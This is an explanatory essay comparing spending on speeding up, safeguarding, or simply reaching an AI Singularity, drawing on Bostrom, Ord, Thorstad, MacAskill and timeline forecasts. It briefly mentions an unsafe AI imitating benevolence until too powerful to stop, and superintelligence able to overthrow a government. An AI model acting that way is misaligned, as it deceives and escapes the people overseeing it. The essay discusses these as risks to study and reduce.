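# Speeding Up, Safeguarding or Simply Reaching a Singularity: Where Resources Do the Most Good

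## What does it mean to speed up, safeguard or merely reach a Singularity?

The technological Singularity is the arrival of artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than humans, after which technology and society change radically and fast. It has not happened and may never happen. People who expect it disagree about where money and work do the most good. Some want to speed it up because it could bring cures for disease and aging, while others want to make it safer because it could kill everyone. A person might instead try to ensure that it happens at all, or just try to live long enough to see it. *Astronomical Waste* (2003), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compares speed, safety and the survival of people now alive, and people have debated how to rank them ever since.

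The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth. He reasoned that minds better than ours would speed up research, including research into making still better minds. I. J. Good had described the same loop in the 1960s and called it an "intelligence explosion". A machine that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design its own successor, which could design the next. John von Neumann had used the word "singularity" in conversation before Vinge's essay, apparently about ordinary technical progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman minds the essence of the singularity.

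A superintelligence is usually defined, following Bostrom's essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, as an intellect that far outperforms the most capable people at almost everything, from scientific research to practical judgement and dealing with others. It could arrive without a Singularity, although most writers treat the two as one event. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) described opposing pressures on an intelligence explosion: each improvement helps AI systems find the next one, but the easy improvements are found first. If the second effect were stronger, superintelligence might develop gradually over decades, without a sudden break. Bostrom (2026) concedes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that there may be no single moment of launch, but assumes one because it makes the trade-offs easier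 to see.

### What the money buys

Spending on speed makes the Singularity arrive sooner. The clearest example is buying a data center, a building full of AI chips. With more chips, a company can train larger models sooner and run more copies of its existing models, including copies that do AI research.

Safety spending raises the chance that the Singularity goes well if it happens. Most of it pays for alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. Yudkowsky and colleagues, writing for what was then the Singularity Institute, made an early list of work to fund. They wanted theorists to study AI designs that keep stable goals while rewriting themselves, and neuroscientists to look into emulating the brains of people with known motivations. They also wanted better forecasting, and international cooperation to prevent an arms race. They worried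 less about malice than that an AI might have other uses for the resources humans need to survive, and that an unsafe system might imitate benevolence until it was too powerful to stop.

Arrival spending raises the chance that a Singularity happens at all, whatever its date or quality. Pandemic defence is an example. A stockpile of protective masks, or a factory that can produce a new vaccine in weeks, makes an engineered virus less likely to destroy the civilisation that would carry out AI research, even though it doesn't advance that research directly.

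Survival spending raises a particular person's chance of reaching a Singularity. The clearest example is a cryonics contract, in which the customer pays a company to preserve their body or brain at very low temperature after legal death, in the hope that later technology can revive them.

Spending on one target can also affect another. A vaccine factory built to protect civilisation also keeps individual people alive during epidemics that would never have threatened it. A data center can run safety experiments, but it can also contribute to the kind of race Yudkowsky and colleagues feared, in which the competitor most willing to give up safety for speed wins.

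Someone who says they merely want to raise the probability of a Singularity may mean that they want it to happen at some point in history, or that they want to be alive when it does. If superintelligence were certain to arrive in 2150 and no earlier, the probability of a Singularity would be 100 percent, but nearly everyone now living would have close to zero chance of seeing it. The two wishes call for different spending. A cryonics contract has no effect on whether civilisation reaches superintelligence, and even a perfect pandemic programme does little to help an 85-year-old with heart failure live to see it.

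### Kinds of risk, and whose lives count

Bostrom defined an existential risk in 2003 as one that threatens to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or to limit severely and forever what it could become. The term therefore also covers a catastrophe that civilisation survives but can never recover from.

The best time for a Singularity depends partly on when the risks occur. Background risk, such as the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war or engineered pandemic, accumulates every year until the Singularity happens. Transition risk is the chance that the Singularity itself ends in catastrophe, and humanity faces it once. Bostrom's 2026 paper compares humanity's position to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering surgery. Without the operation, the patient has a small chance of dying each day, but that risk adds up. The operation concentrates a much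 larger risk into one afternoon. Waiting makes sense if a more skilful surgeon is on the way and the patient is likely to survive until the surgeon arrives.

Comparing such gambles requires calculating their expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a million lives has an expected value of a thousand lives.

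The sum also depends on whose lives count. On the impersonal view, all lives that could exist count, including those of people not yet conceived. On the person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist, or who will exist whatever anyone chooses, count. In practice, this second group includes almost only people alive today, as Bostrom explains in his 2003 essay. Any decision large enough to alter the course of history also alters who meets whom and which sperm fertilises which egg. Different choices therefore lead to different sets of future people, and almost no one in those sets is better or worse off for the choice.

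Few philosophers would rely on the person-affecting view alone. Bostrom uses only this view in his 2026 paper, but he wrote in a LessWrong discussion, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, that he would not argue it is correct. He treats it as one possible component of a more complex ethics, worth studying by itself before combining it with the rest.

### The chance that a person benefits

Let T be the date at which superintelligence arrives. For someone alive now to benefit, civilisation has to get there, the event has to go well, and the person has to be still alive, or revivable, when it comes:

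*chance that a person benefits = a(T) × g(T) × s(T)*

Here a is the chance that civilisation reaches the Singularity, g is the chance that the Singularity goes well if it happens (one minus the transition risk), and s is the chance that the person is there to see it. Each factor is conditional on the ones before it. A nuclear war that ends civilisation belongs in a, so s should cover only deaths in a world that survives; otherwise the war would count twice. On the impersonal view, it doesn't matter who benefits, so s drops out and the chance of a good outcome is a(T) × g(T).

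Background risk is one reason a falls below one. Another is that a Singularity may prove impossible. Vinge took this seriously in 1993, citing Roger Penrose's and John Searle's arguments against machine minds. He also cited the conjecture that single neurons compute far more than most researchers supposed, in which case hardware might level off well short of the brain. No amount of spending can raise that part of a. Governments could also ban the technology permanently. Vinge doubted that they could enforce a ban, because the military and economic advantages of each advance are so large that forbidding it "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

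An earlier T raises a, because there are fewer years of background risk, and it raises s, because fewer people have died by then. But it may lower g, because safety researchers have had less time. Most disputes in this field are about the size of that last effect.

Estimating s requires the mortality hazard, the chance per year that a living person dies. Bostrom's 2026 model assumes an average remaining life of 40 years and spreads the deaths evenly, which gives a hazard of 2.5 percent a year. That is too high for short delays. The same paper puts deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75 percent of the eight billion or so people now alive. The figures differ because most people die in old age, so a population with 40 years left on average loses few of its members in the next five. A constant hazard therefore overstates deaths during a short wait by a factor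 of about three. It also hides the fact that the old and the ill lose far more of their s in a year than the young do. Bostrom notes that, on grounds of self-interest, the old and the ill should want an earlier date.

Because the factors are multiplied, raising any of them by the same proportion has the same effect on the product. With invented values of a = 0.95, g = 0.70 and s = 0.80, the chance is 0.532, and raising any one of the three by 5 percent of itself increases the chance to 0.559. But adding five percentage points to g, the lowest of the three, raises the product by 7.1 percent, while adding five points to a raises it by only 5.3 percent and brings a to its maximum of 1. Someone who thinks civilisation is nearly certain to reach superintelligence therefore has little to gain from arrival spending, however cheap it is. There is a great deal to gain from safety if one thinks the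 transition will probably go badly.

By the same arithmetic, waiting a year improves the product only if g rises by a larger proportion than a and s together fall. Suppose, for illustration, that background risk is 0.2 percent a year. To justify the wait, g would have to rise from 0.70 to about 0.719 with Bostrom's constant hazard, or to about 0.707 with the actual death rate. Without s, 0.7014 is enough, ignoring any good the lost year itself would have held. A safety programme that raised g from 0.70 to 0.705 would therefore justify a year's wait on the impersonal view but not on the person-affecting one, even if both sides agreed on every fact.

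Nobody knows T, so a real calculation has to average a × g × s over all the dates that seem possible. The formula also measures only the chance of benefiting, not how much anyone gains or loses. A 20-year-old whom a failed Singularity kills loses some sixty years of ordinary life, and the formula leaves that loss out. The omission hardly matters if success means a life expectancy of around 1,400 years, Bostrom's estimate for people who keep the mortality of a healthy 20-year-old, but it would matter a lot if success added only a couple of decades.

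### How soon it might come

In 1993 Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Many forecasters now expect it near the end of that period, though they do not all define it the same way.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published some of the shortest timelines in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use two milestones. The first, a "Superhuman AI Researcher", exists once a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best without AI. The forecasters all think this will likely happen in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The second, "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and is much closer to a Singularity. They give it a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028.

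Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given the first milestone only even odds before 2029. They changed their minds mainly because METR, an AI evaluation group, estimated that the AI company Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI itself. That estimate is rough, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. But several of the simple trend lines that Lifland and colleagues drew also reach the first milestone between mid-2027 and mid-2028, even without allowing for any further acceleration from AI.

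Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, sounds equally bullish but is forecasting something weaker. In an interview with Hannah Fry, he gave even odds to minimal artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Minimal AGI is an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Legg expected full AGI, which covers exceptional feats such as new scientific theories, three to six years later, and placed superintelligence beyond both. Counting from 2028, that puts full AGI in the early 2030s and a Singularity later still.

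Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who debated Kokotajlo on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, makes the best-argued case for a longer wait. According to Patel's summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil sees about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo sees a chance of more than 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They disagree mainly about whether software can improve itself on a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of data, with each generation of AI using them so much more efficiently that ten years of progress fit into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for such a loop is too thin to assign it a high probability. Kokotajlo expects that once AI research is fully automated, present weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data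 will quickly disappear.

Other forecasts fall in between or close to Kokotajlo's. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, told Patel in an interview, *Paul Christiano* (2026), that without a slowdown there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year.

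Recent experience supports the shorter estimates. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders were only a little too optimistic. But these were forecasts of steady progress over a year or two, so accuracy on them is weak evidence about whether AI progress will suddenly start to speed up further progress.

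The gap between the camps matters for people now alive. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 740 million people would die in the twelve years between an arrival in 2028 and one in 2040.

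## If all future lives count, is speed or safety worth more?

The people who die while a Singularity is delayed also count on the impersonal view, but they are a tiny part of the loss. A civilisation that could settle other stars might support far more people than have ever lived on Earth, and those people do not exist while settlement is delayed. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argued that this reasoning ultimately favours safety, even though the loss from delay seems to be an overwhelming argument for speed.

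### What a second of delay costs

Bostrom bases his estimate on the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own and contains roughly 10¹³ stars. He assumes that a civilisation could get 10⁴² computing operations a second from each star, using molecular technology that is still theoretical but that he considers feasible. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷ operations a second, so each star could run 10²⁵ simulated people at once, and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. If each of them lives for about a century, a century's delay means losing 10³⁸ lives. Dividing by the three billion seconds in a century gives a few times 10²⁸, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹ lives lost per second.

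He gives a much lower figure for the many people who doubt that a simulation could be a person. If ten billion biological humans could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ of them, and each second of delay would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives, over a thousand times the present population of Earth.

The lives count as a loss only if they would have been worth living. Bostrom considers this a modest assumption, because most people think that even present lives are worth living, and a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could surely provide tolerable conditions. If he is right, bringing settlement forward by one second does more good than almost any charity could.

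### Why one percentage point outweighs ten million years

However, a delay leaves most of the future intact. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a civilisation loses only one of those years by starting a year late, but all of them by dying out before it starts.

Suppose the future will last τ years, at a roughly constant value, and that the chance of reaching it is p (the product of a and g). Its expected value is then p × τ. A delay of d years costs p × d, and raising p by a small amount Δp gains Δp × τ. The two are equal when

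*d = τ × Δp / p*

If the future lasts one billion years, p is close to 1 and the gain is one percentage point, then d is 10 million years. Bostrom writes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of "over 10 million years", since the future could last several billion years. If p were only 0.5, the same reduction would be worth a delay twice as long. He concludes that utilitarians who count all future lives should make reducing existential risk their priority "number one, two, three and four".

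This arithmetic assumes that twice as many good lives are about twice as good. Bostrom allows for some exceptions. For example, part of a civilisation's value might come from its diversity, which would grow more slowly than its population. His conclusion still holds as long as a significant part of the value grows roughly in proportion to the number of good lives.

Bostrom's argument is much more sensitive to discounting, which means giving benefits less weight the later they come. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, even an endless future is worth only 100 present years, and reducing risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of about one year. At 0.1 percent, it justifies about ten. Bostrom writes that his argument can accommodate some discounting, but a constant rate would have to be tiny. Most moral philosophers reject discounting welfare just because it comes later. Toby Ord,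 in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, adds that people in experiments are roughly indifferent to timing when the benefits go to others, such as their children or future generations. Economists have good reasons to discount money, since later recipients will probably be richer, but those reasons do not apply to welfare itself.

The value of reducing extinction risk is proportional to how long humanity could last. If that were only 10,000 years, cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth a century of delay. The reduction also has to be permanent, because a programme that prevents a catastrophe in 2030 saves a billion years only if nothing else destroys civilisation in 2130.

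Another way to measure the loss from delay is to count the galaxies we could no longer reach. The space between clusters of galaxies is expanding ever faster, so each year some galaxies pass beyond the reach of anything that leaves Earth afterwards, even light. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that about 20 billion galaxies are still within reach and that roughly three become unreachable every year. The reachable volume shrinks by about one part in five billion a year. Losing 1 percent of it would take 50 million years, so by this measure reducing risk by one percentage point is worth a delay five times as long as Bostrom's.

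The two figures differ because they measure different losses. Bostrom counts the energy wasted while stars shine on empty planets, and Ord counts the galaxies that nobody will ever reach. On either measure, a delay of a few years loses very little. Waiting from 2028 to 2040 would lose about one part in 400 million of the reachable universe, and any safety work that raised the chance of success by more than that would justify the wait. Ord had already used the same rate in *The Precipice* (2020) to argue against "a grand strategy of haste". His calculation assumes that the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts, though he warns that cosmologists have not settled this.

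Someone who counts all future lives can still have a reason to hurry, but it has to be the danger of waiting rather than the loss of galaxies as they recede out of reach. Even a background risk of 0.2 percent a year would reduce expected value ten million times as much as that loss.

### When progress also brings the end closer

Bostrom argues that speed is good but far less valuable than safety. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord asks whether speed is good at all. He imagines a burst of effort that puts every kind of progress, from science to moral norms, permanently one year ahead of schedule. Since life has tended to improve, people in each later year would be better off than without the burst. Economists who reach this conclusion usually assume an endless future, in which there is always a better year to bring forward. Ord finds this "troublingly reminiscent of a Ponzi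 scheme", which pays each investor with the next one's money. If humanity's time is finite, the total value of advancing progress depends on what brings humanity to an end.

Take an invented civilisation with five years left, whose welfare rises from 10 units a year to 40 and then levels off:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 140 |
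| One year ahead, fixed end | 20 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 170 |
| One year ahead, end also a year earlier | 20 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 130 |

If the civilisation will end on a fixed date, because an asteroid is coming or the sun is burning out, the advance skips a year worth 10 units and adds one worth 40, for a net gain of 30. But progress itself may cause the end, for instance by leading to a weapon that soon destroys whoever invents it. The end then comes a year sooner and no extra year replaces the skipped one, for a net loss of 10. Ord compares this to skipping an early track on an album that gets better as it goes on, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one good song fewer.

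Ord does not say which kind of end is more likely. He says he is not arguing against progress, but he objects that historians and economists have defended it without asking this question. A fixed end need not be likely for faster progress to be worthwhile, though. If q is the chance that the end has a fixed date, a year's advance is worth q times the welfare of a final year, minus the welfare of a present one. The advance is therefore good on average when q exceeds the ratio of present to final welfare, which is 25 percent in the table. Ord points out that if final years are ten times as good as present ones, a 10 percent chance of a fixed end is enough, and he calls this a promising way to rescue the case for progress. If Bostrom's vision of a settled supercluster is right, final years could be billions of times as good as present ones, and even a remote chance of a fixed end would be enough.

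*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, an essay written in reply to Ord, argues similarly that people should act as if they live in a world with a fixed end, because most of the value lies in such worlds. Its reasoning is that civilisations that survive until something external kills them have probably spread more widely, governed themselves more wisely and lasted longer than those that destroy themselves. The essay acknowledges that slowing down would be better if worlds where progress brings the end closer were 15 times as likely, and worlds with a fixed end only 10 times as valuable. Ord's condition also favours slowing down if the factor of ten applies to final years, since odds of 15 to one leave a 6 percent chance of a fixed end, and speeding up requires 10 percent. A more serious problem, which the essay also concedes, is that going faster may make self-destruction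 more likely, and that would put the whole remaining future at risk, not just one year of it.

Other readers questioned whether the present has positive value. If farmed animals suffer enough to outweigh the good in human lives, and progress will eventually end factory farming, then skipping the present is a gain. Ord's formula allows for this, because when faster progress also brings humanity's end forward, the loss equals the value of the skipped time. If that value is negative, skipping it raises the total.

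A year's lead could last, since nothing obvious would pull civilisation back onto its old schedule. The technology of the year 3000 depends on what people have discovered by then and hardly at all on the date. Some doubted this because the measurable effects of most interventions, such as those in global health, fade within decades. The conclusion also doesn't require every later event to happen exactly one year early. Suppose progress is erratic and the risk of extinction depends only on how far it has got. The expected value of the future then equals that of what people enjoy before the next stage plus that of everything from that stage on. Jumping straight to the next stage gives up the value of the period in between, so it is worthwhile only if that period is worth little or civilisation might well end before completing it.

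Ord's argument does not refute one defence of progress, which is that societies without growth may decay rather than stay stable, and so become more vulnerable to every kind of disaster. Ord accepts that progress may be better than stagnation. But he notes that stability would be a reason to speed up growth in an economy growing at 2 percent, and might be a reason not to in one growing at 5 percent.

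The objection most relevant to AI is that nobody can advance everything at once. A data center advances AI but leaves courts, treaties and moral thinking roughly where they were. Ord's answer is uncomfortable for people who want to speed up AI. If advancing all progress would be harmful but advancing some parts would be good, then the other parts must be worse than average to advance. He suspects that these include the technologies most likely to bring about an early end to humanity, and that moral and institutional progress might be better to advance.

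*Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* treats Bostrom's own case for speed as describing a temporary advance: civilisation spreads through the galaxies earlier, but the stars still die when they would have anyway. The cause of humanity's end then makes no difference, and the advance is worth having as long as it lasts until some better period. But if a Singularity kills everyone, speeding it up by a year takes away a year of ordinary life. On the impersonal view, even that loss is trivial compared with the future at stake, so almost all the harm from haste comes from the safety work that nobody had time to do.

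### Why an advance doesn't grow with the future

In the same work Ord explains more generally why safety tends to win. He draws the value of humanity at each moment as a curve, so that the area under it is the value of the whole future. An advance shifts the curve sideways. With a fixed end it adds

*(value of a final year − value of a present year) × years gained*

and the length of the future does not appear. A million-year future and a billion-year future gain equally from a year's advance if they end at the same level of welfare. Reducing existential risk, by contrast, multiplies the entire area. In a civilisation with an 80 percent chance of survival, one more percentage point raises the expected value of everything to come by 1.25 percent, since 81 divided by 80 is 1.0125.

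If humanity has a million years ahead of it, the typical lifespan of a species, and spends most of them at a high plateau, advancing progress by a year is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in its chance of survival. Ord thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve. Moving all progress forward by a year might take the combined work of everyone alive for a year. That comparison applies less well to the Singularity alone, because a company could plausibly bring one technology forward by months with far less effort. Even so, the company would have to bring it forward by ten thousand years to do as much good as raising humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point.

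Speed could rival safety if it changed the pace of progress permanently, so that civilisation achieved in every hundred years what would otherwise have taken 101. If the date of humanity's end is fixed, the value of such a change grows with the length of the future, provided that humanity's last years are better than its average ones. But someone else would probably have made the same change a little later. People invented agriculture independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever did it first only brought it forward. Likewise, if several companies are close to building superintelligence, the first to build it only brings it forward.

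### What if the danger never passes?

Bostrom's percentage point is a reduction in the total risk over all of time, whereas a successful safety programme reduces the risk in its own century by a point. David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, counts confusing the two among the errors that inflate estimates of the value of safety. If every later century is as dangerous as this one, the descendants of the people a programme saves will probably die out before long.

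Another of his papers, *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023), works out the consequences with a model that Ord had used before him. In the model, every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which is four centuries at a risk of 20 percent and almost a thousand at 0.1 percent. If humanity survives this century, the century and the expected future beyond it are together worth v/r. At 20 percent, that is five centuries, so halving this century's risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of getting five centuries, a gain of half a century. At 2 percent, it is fifty centuries, and halving the risk adds one percentage point, which is again a gain of half a century. Eliminating this century's risk altogether is worth exactly one century at any level of risk.

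In this model, a higher risk makes removing each percentage point of it less valuable, because there is less future to save, although pessimism about risk is usually a reason to spend more on safety. At a risk of 20 percent a century, removing one point is worth about five years of human existence instead of ten million, which makes speed a serious alternative to safety. If the risk stayed that high even after the Singularity, a safety programme that removed one point but delayed the Singularity by a decade would lose about twice as much as it gained.

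More optimistic assumptions raise the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. *High risk, low reward* also considers a civilisation whose value grows with the square of time, so that the tenth century from now is a hundred times as good as this one. If the risk is 20 percent per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth less than five present centuries. If value doesn't grow, cutting the risk in every future century by a tenth is worth just over half a present century.

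A "time of perils", a short period of high risk followed by lasting safety, can restore Bostrom's enormous numbers. If the risk is 20 percent a century for two centuries and then falls to 0.01 percent, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries. If the perils last twenty centuries, the same cut is worth only three. In Thorstad's analogy, someone who has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of a weekend should do everything possible to survive until Monday, but someone who faces the same chance every day for a year would do better to enjoy the time left.

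Thorstad doubts that the time of perils will be short. Ord and others hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds this too vague to support a fall in risk of several orders of magnitude. He argues that even if all countries merged into one that cared about all its citizens, reducing existential risk would be at most about twenty times as important to it as it is to the largest countries today, because they already contain at least a twentieth of humanity. He also doubts that richer societies will become safe by spending more on safety, because safety technology can itself be dangerous. For example, a system for pushing asteroids away from Earth could also be used to push one towards it.

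These doubts leave out the most important possibility here, that AI might end the perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), an earlier version of Thorstad's argument, criticises only arguments for a time of perils that do not appeal to AI. The later paper sets aside the possibility of a single controlling entity. People who expect a Singularity often expect something like this. If they are right, most of the danger lies in the transition, the perils last decades, and a percentage point is worth millions of years again. If they are wrong, either a safe Singularity or a fast one gains humanity only a few centuries.

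Matthew Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, objected to Thorstad that space settlement might also end the perils. Ord's work on the reachable universe offers some support, because a civilisation spread over many independent worlds can outlast the loss of any one of them. But he adds that wars and ideologies could still spread between galaxies while they remain in contact.

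Safety can come out ahead even if we aren't confident in either escape. If a safe future of a billion years has a probability of just 1 percent, and humanity otherwise lasts a few centuries, the expected length of the future is still about ten million years, and a percentage point of survival is worth 100,000 years of delay. Thorstad mentions a standard worry that this sort of reasoning lets tiny chances of vast rewards determine every decision. The worry is serious when the chance is one in a trillion, but much less so when it is one in a hundred. Thorstad's argument would have to lower the probability of lasting safety far below one in a hundred before a few years of speed could compete with a percentage point of survival.

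### Survival is not the only thing that lasts

Humanity could lose the future through extinction or through a long but mediocre existence. In Ord's framework, making every future moment 1 percent better is worth the same as a 1 percent relative increase in the chance of survival, because both raise the future's expected value by 1 percent. Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis used the term "trajectory change" for a change in where civilisation is heading, as opposed to how soon it gets there. Ord uses the term for changes in how good the future is as well as in how long it lasts.

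In *Introducing Better Futures*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, William MacAskill (2025) argues that improving the future deserves about as much priority as making sure there is one. He and the economist Philip Trammell set out the reasoning in *The basic case for better futures* (MacAskill and Trammell, 2025), which defines the expected value of the future as S × F. S ("Surviving") is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. F ("Flourishing") is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids that loss, as a share of the best it could feasibly achieve.

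Suppose that S is 80 percent and F is 10 percent. The future is then worth 8 percent of the best one. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe raises that to 10 percent, whereas making every surviving future as good as possible raises it to 80 percent. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* quotes this calculation, in which the second gain is 36 times as large as the first (72 percentage points instead of 2). Raising F from 10 to 12.5 percent does as much good as eliminating the risk.

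The result depends heavily on the 10 percent figure. If surviving civilisations could expect to achieve 90 percent of what is possible, eliminating the risk would add 18 points and perfecting the future only 8. As with a, g and s, the lowest factor offers the most room for gain. People's estimates of F vary with their moral views far more than their estimates of S do. Those who think a large population living comfortable lives is close to ideal will give F a high value, while those who think a small moral error, repeated across a supercluster, would waste most of its potential will give it a low one.

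MacAskill regards tractability, how much effort can achieve, as the strongest objection to his view. People can name measures that would make a pandemic less likely, but it is harder to name one that would make civilisation better in a million years. This is because, in Ord's framework, an improvement counts in full only if it would never have happened otherwise, and later generations can usually discover a moral truth or reform an institution for themselves. Preventing extinction easily meets this condition, because no later generation could undo an extinction. Improving the quality of the future meets it only if something makes the values of one period permanent. A Singularity could do that if the first superintelligent systems went on enforcing whatever goals their makers had given them, and work on those goals beforehand might then have effects as lasting as work on survival.

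The disagreement is also partly about definitions. Existential risk already covers more than extinction, and Ord suggests that a future could reach up to about a tenth of its potential and still count as an existential catastrophe. MacAskill's example is at that boundary. On a broad definition, the work he recommends is therefore safety spending with a higher standard for what it means for the Singularity to go well. The case for that work doesn't support speed, because the same arithmetic applies to quality as to survival. With a billion years ahead, raising F from 10 percent to 10.1 percent would also be worth a delay of ten million years.

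## Is any Singularity better than none?

In the late 1990s, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known advocates of AI safety, worried mainly that civilisation would end before it reached a better future. In 1999 he wrote on a transhumanist mailing list that, from an altruistic point of view, it made no difference whether the Singularity came at once or in ten thousand years, and that humanity was sure to create one if it survived. He was in a hurry because he put humanity's chances of survival at no more than 30 percent. He expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, and perhaps as early as 2003, in which microscopic self-copying machines could destroy all life. His most realistic date for a self-improving AI was 2020, which would be too late. He told the list that this was "why I'm not being picky about what kind of Singularity I'll accept".

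### A plan to outrun nanotechnology

Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, proposed funding a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a human and redesign itself until it was far more intelligent. He set a deadline of 2010, preferably 2005. Success meant at least one superhuman mind existed that was powerful enough to prevent catastrophe. Failure meant something had wiped out all intelligent life in the Solar System, though he allowed that a war with billions of deaths would probably be a partial failure. Neither definition covered the superhuman mind's goals. He assumed that the AI would improve itself until it could "decide what to do next".

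Yudkowsky thought no single team could afford to write such a program, so volunteers would develop the core software in the open, as they had Linux. An industry would then grow up around it. He proposed selling AI first as an intelligent debugger for programmers, because companies spent so much on software that they would pay for anything that made it much cheaper to write. Companies competing to improve the tool would do much of the research at their own expense. A nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, would pay for the first prototype and for the final project, including time on rented supercomputers. It would start with one or two programmers and grow to a couple of dozen people, funded mostly by Silicon Valley millionaires. He also wanted to fund publicity, and to be ready to fight or evade regulation of AI, if necessary by moving the project to Australia or China.

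After founding the Institute in July 2000, he called much of the plan obsolete because he now believed a small private team could build a seed AI. The Institute expected its AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

Yudkowsky later said that he had formed this strategy without considering safety. He regarded any step towards superintelligence as purely good. He began to think about how to give an AI a morality only as a contingency plan, in case life turned out to have no meaning that a superintelligence could discover. By 2001 he accepted that AI could be dangerous and dropped the open-source project, but he was as impatient as before, and the Institute still meant to start programming as soon as it had the money.

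He later blamed the way he had changed his mind. He had admitted a 10 percent chance that he was wrong, and then a 20 percent chance, so he never had to face one large error and could repair the case for haste after each small one. He decided he should have stopped and rethought everything. In 2002 he still thought the original plan might have worked. He thought all that mattered in the end was that he had started working full time on the technical problem of AI morality. By 2010 he and his colleagues were asking for research into AI designs with stable goals.

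No nanotechnological war had happened by the end of 2015, and nobody has built the self-copying machines Yudkowsky feared. Nobody had built a superintelligence by 2010 or 2020 either. Humanity's survival is only weak evidence against a forecast that put the chance of survival at 30 percent, but the absence of the technology is strong evidence against it. If donors had believed Yudkowsky and the project had succeeded on schedule, humanity would have faced the full transition risk, with almost no safety research, to avoid a war that didn't happen.

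### Which danger to face first

Bostrom made a more careful argument for getting superintelligence early in a 2002 paper on existential risks. He accepted that superintelligence has dangers of its own, but thought humanity would have to face them at some point. He argued that it would be better for superintelligence to arrive before nanotechnology, because it can advise on policy and speed up work on defences against nanotechnology, which shortens the period between the first self-copying weapons and a reliable defence. Getting nanotechnology first does little to make superintelligence safer.

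*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) compares the risks using figures from Ord's *The Precipice*. Ord gives AI a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. He gives engineered pandemics one chance in 30, and two less specific groups of man-made dangers one in 30 and one in 50. The combined risk from these other dangers is about 8 percent. If humanity has to survive them before facing AI, its chance of getting through is 0.92 × 0.90, or about 83 percent. If it faces AI first, and a good superintelligence then removes the other dangers, the chance is 90 percent.

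The better order therefore lowers the risk by seven percentage points, if achieving it adds no other risk. McAleese objects that speeding up AI so that it comes first leaves less time to make it safe. On these figures, speeding it up does more harm than good if it raises the transition risk from 10 percent to more than about 17 percent. McAleese guesses that a year of alignment research removes about one percentage point, so bringing AI forward by more than seven years would cancel the gain. He prefers to change the order by slowing down the other dangerous technologies, which doesn't change when superintelligence arrives. Bostrom calls this kind of policy, which also includes speeding up protective technologies, differential technological development.

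### When a year's delay pays

On the impersonal view, waiting a year improves the chance of a good outcome as long as

*transition risk removed in a year > background risk in that year × g*

where g is the chance that the Singularity would go well now. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, traces this condition to Binder (2021) and to Bostrom's work on timing. The factor g belongs there because a catastrophe during the wait costs nothing extra in the cases where the Singularity would have failed anyway.

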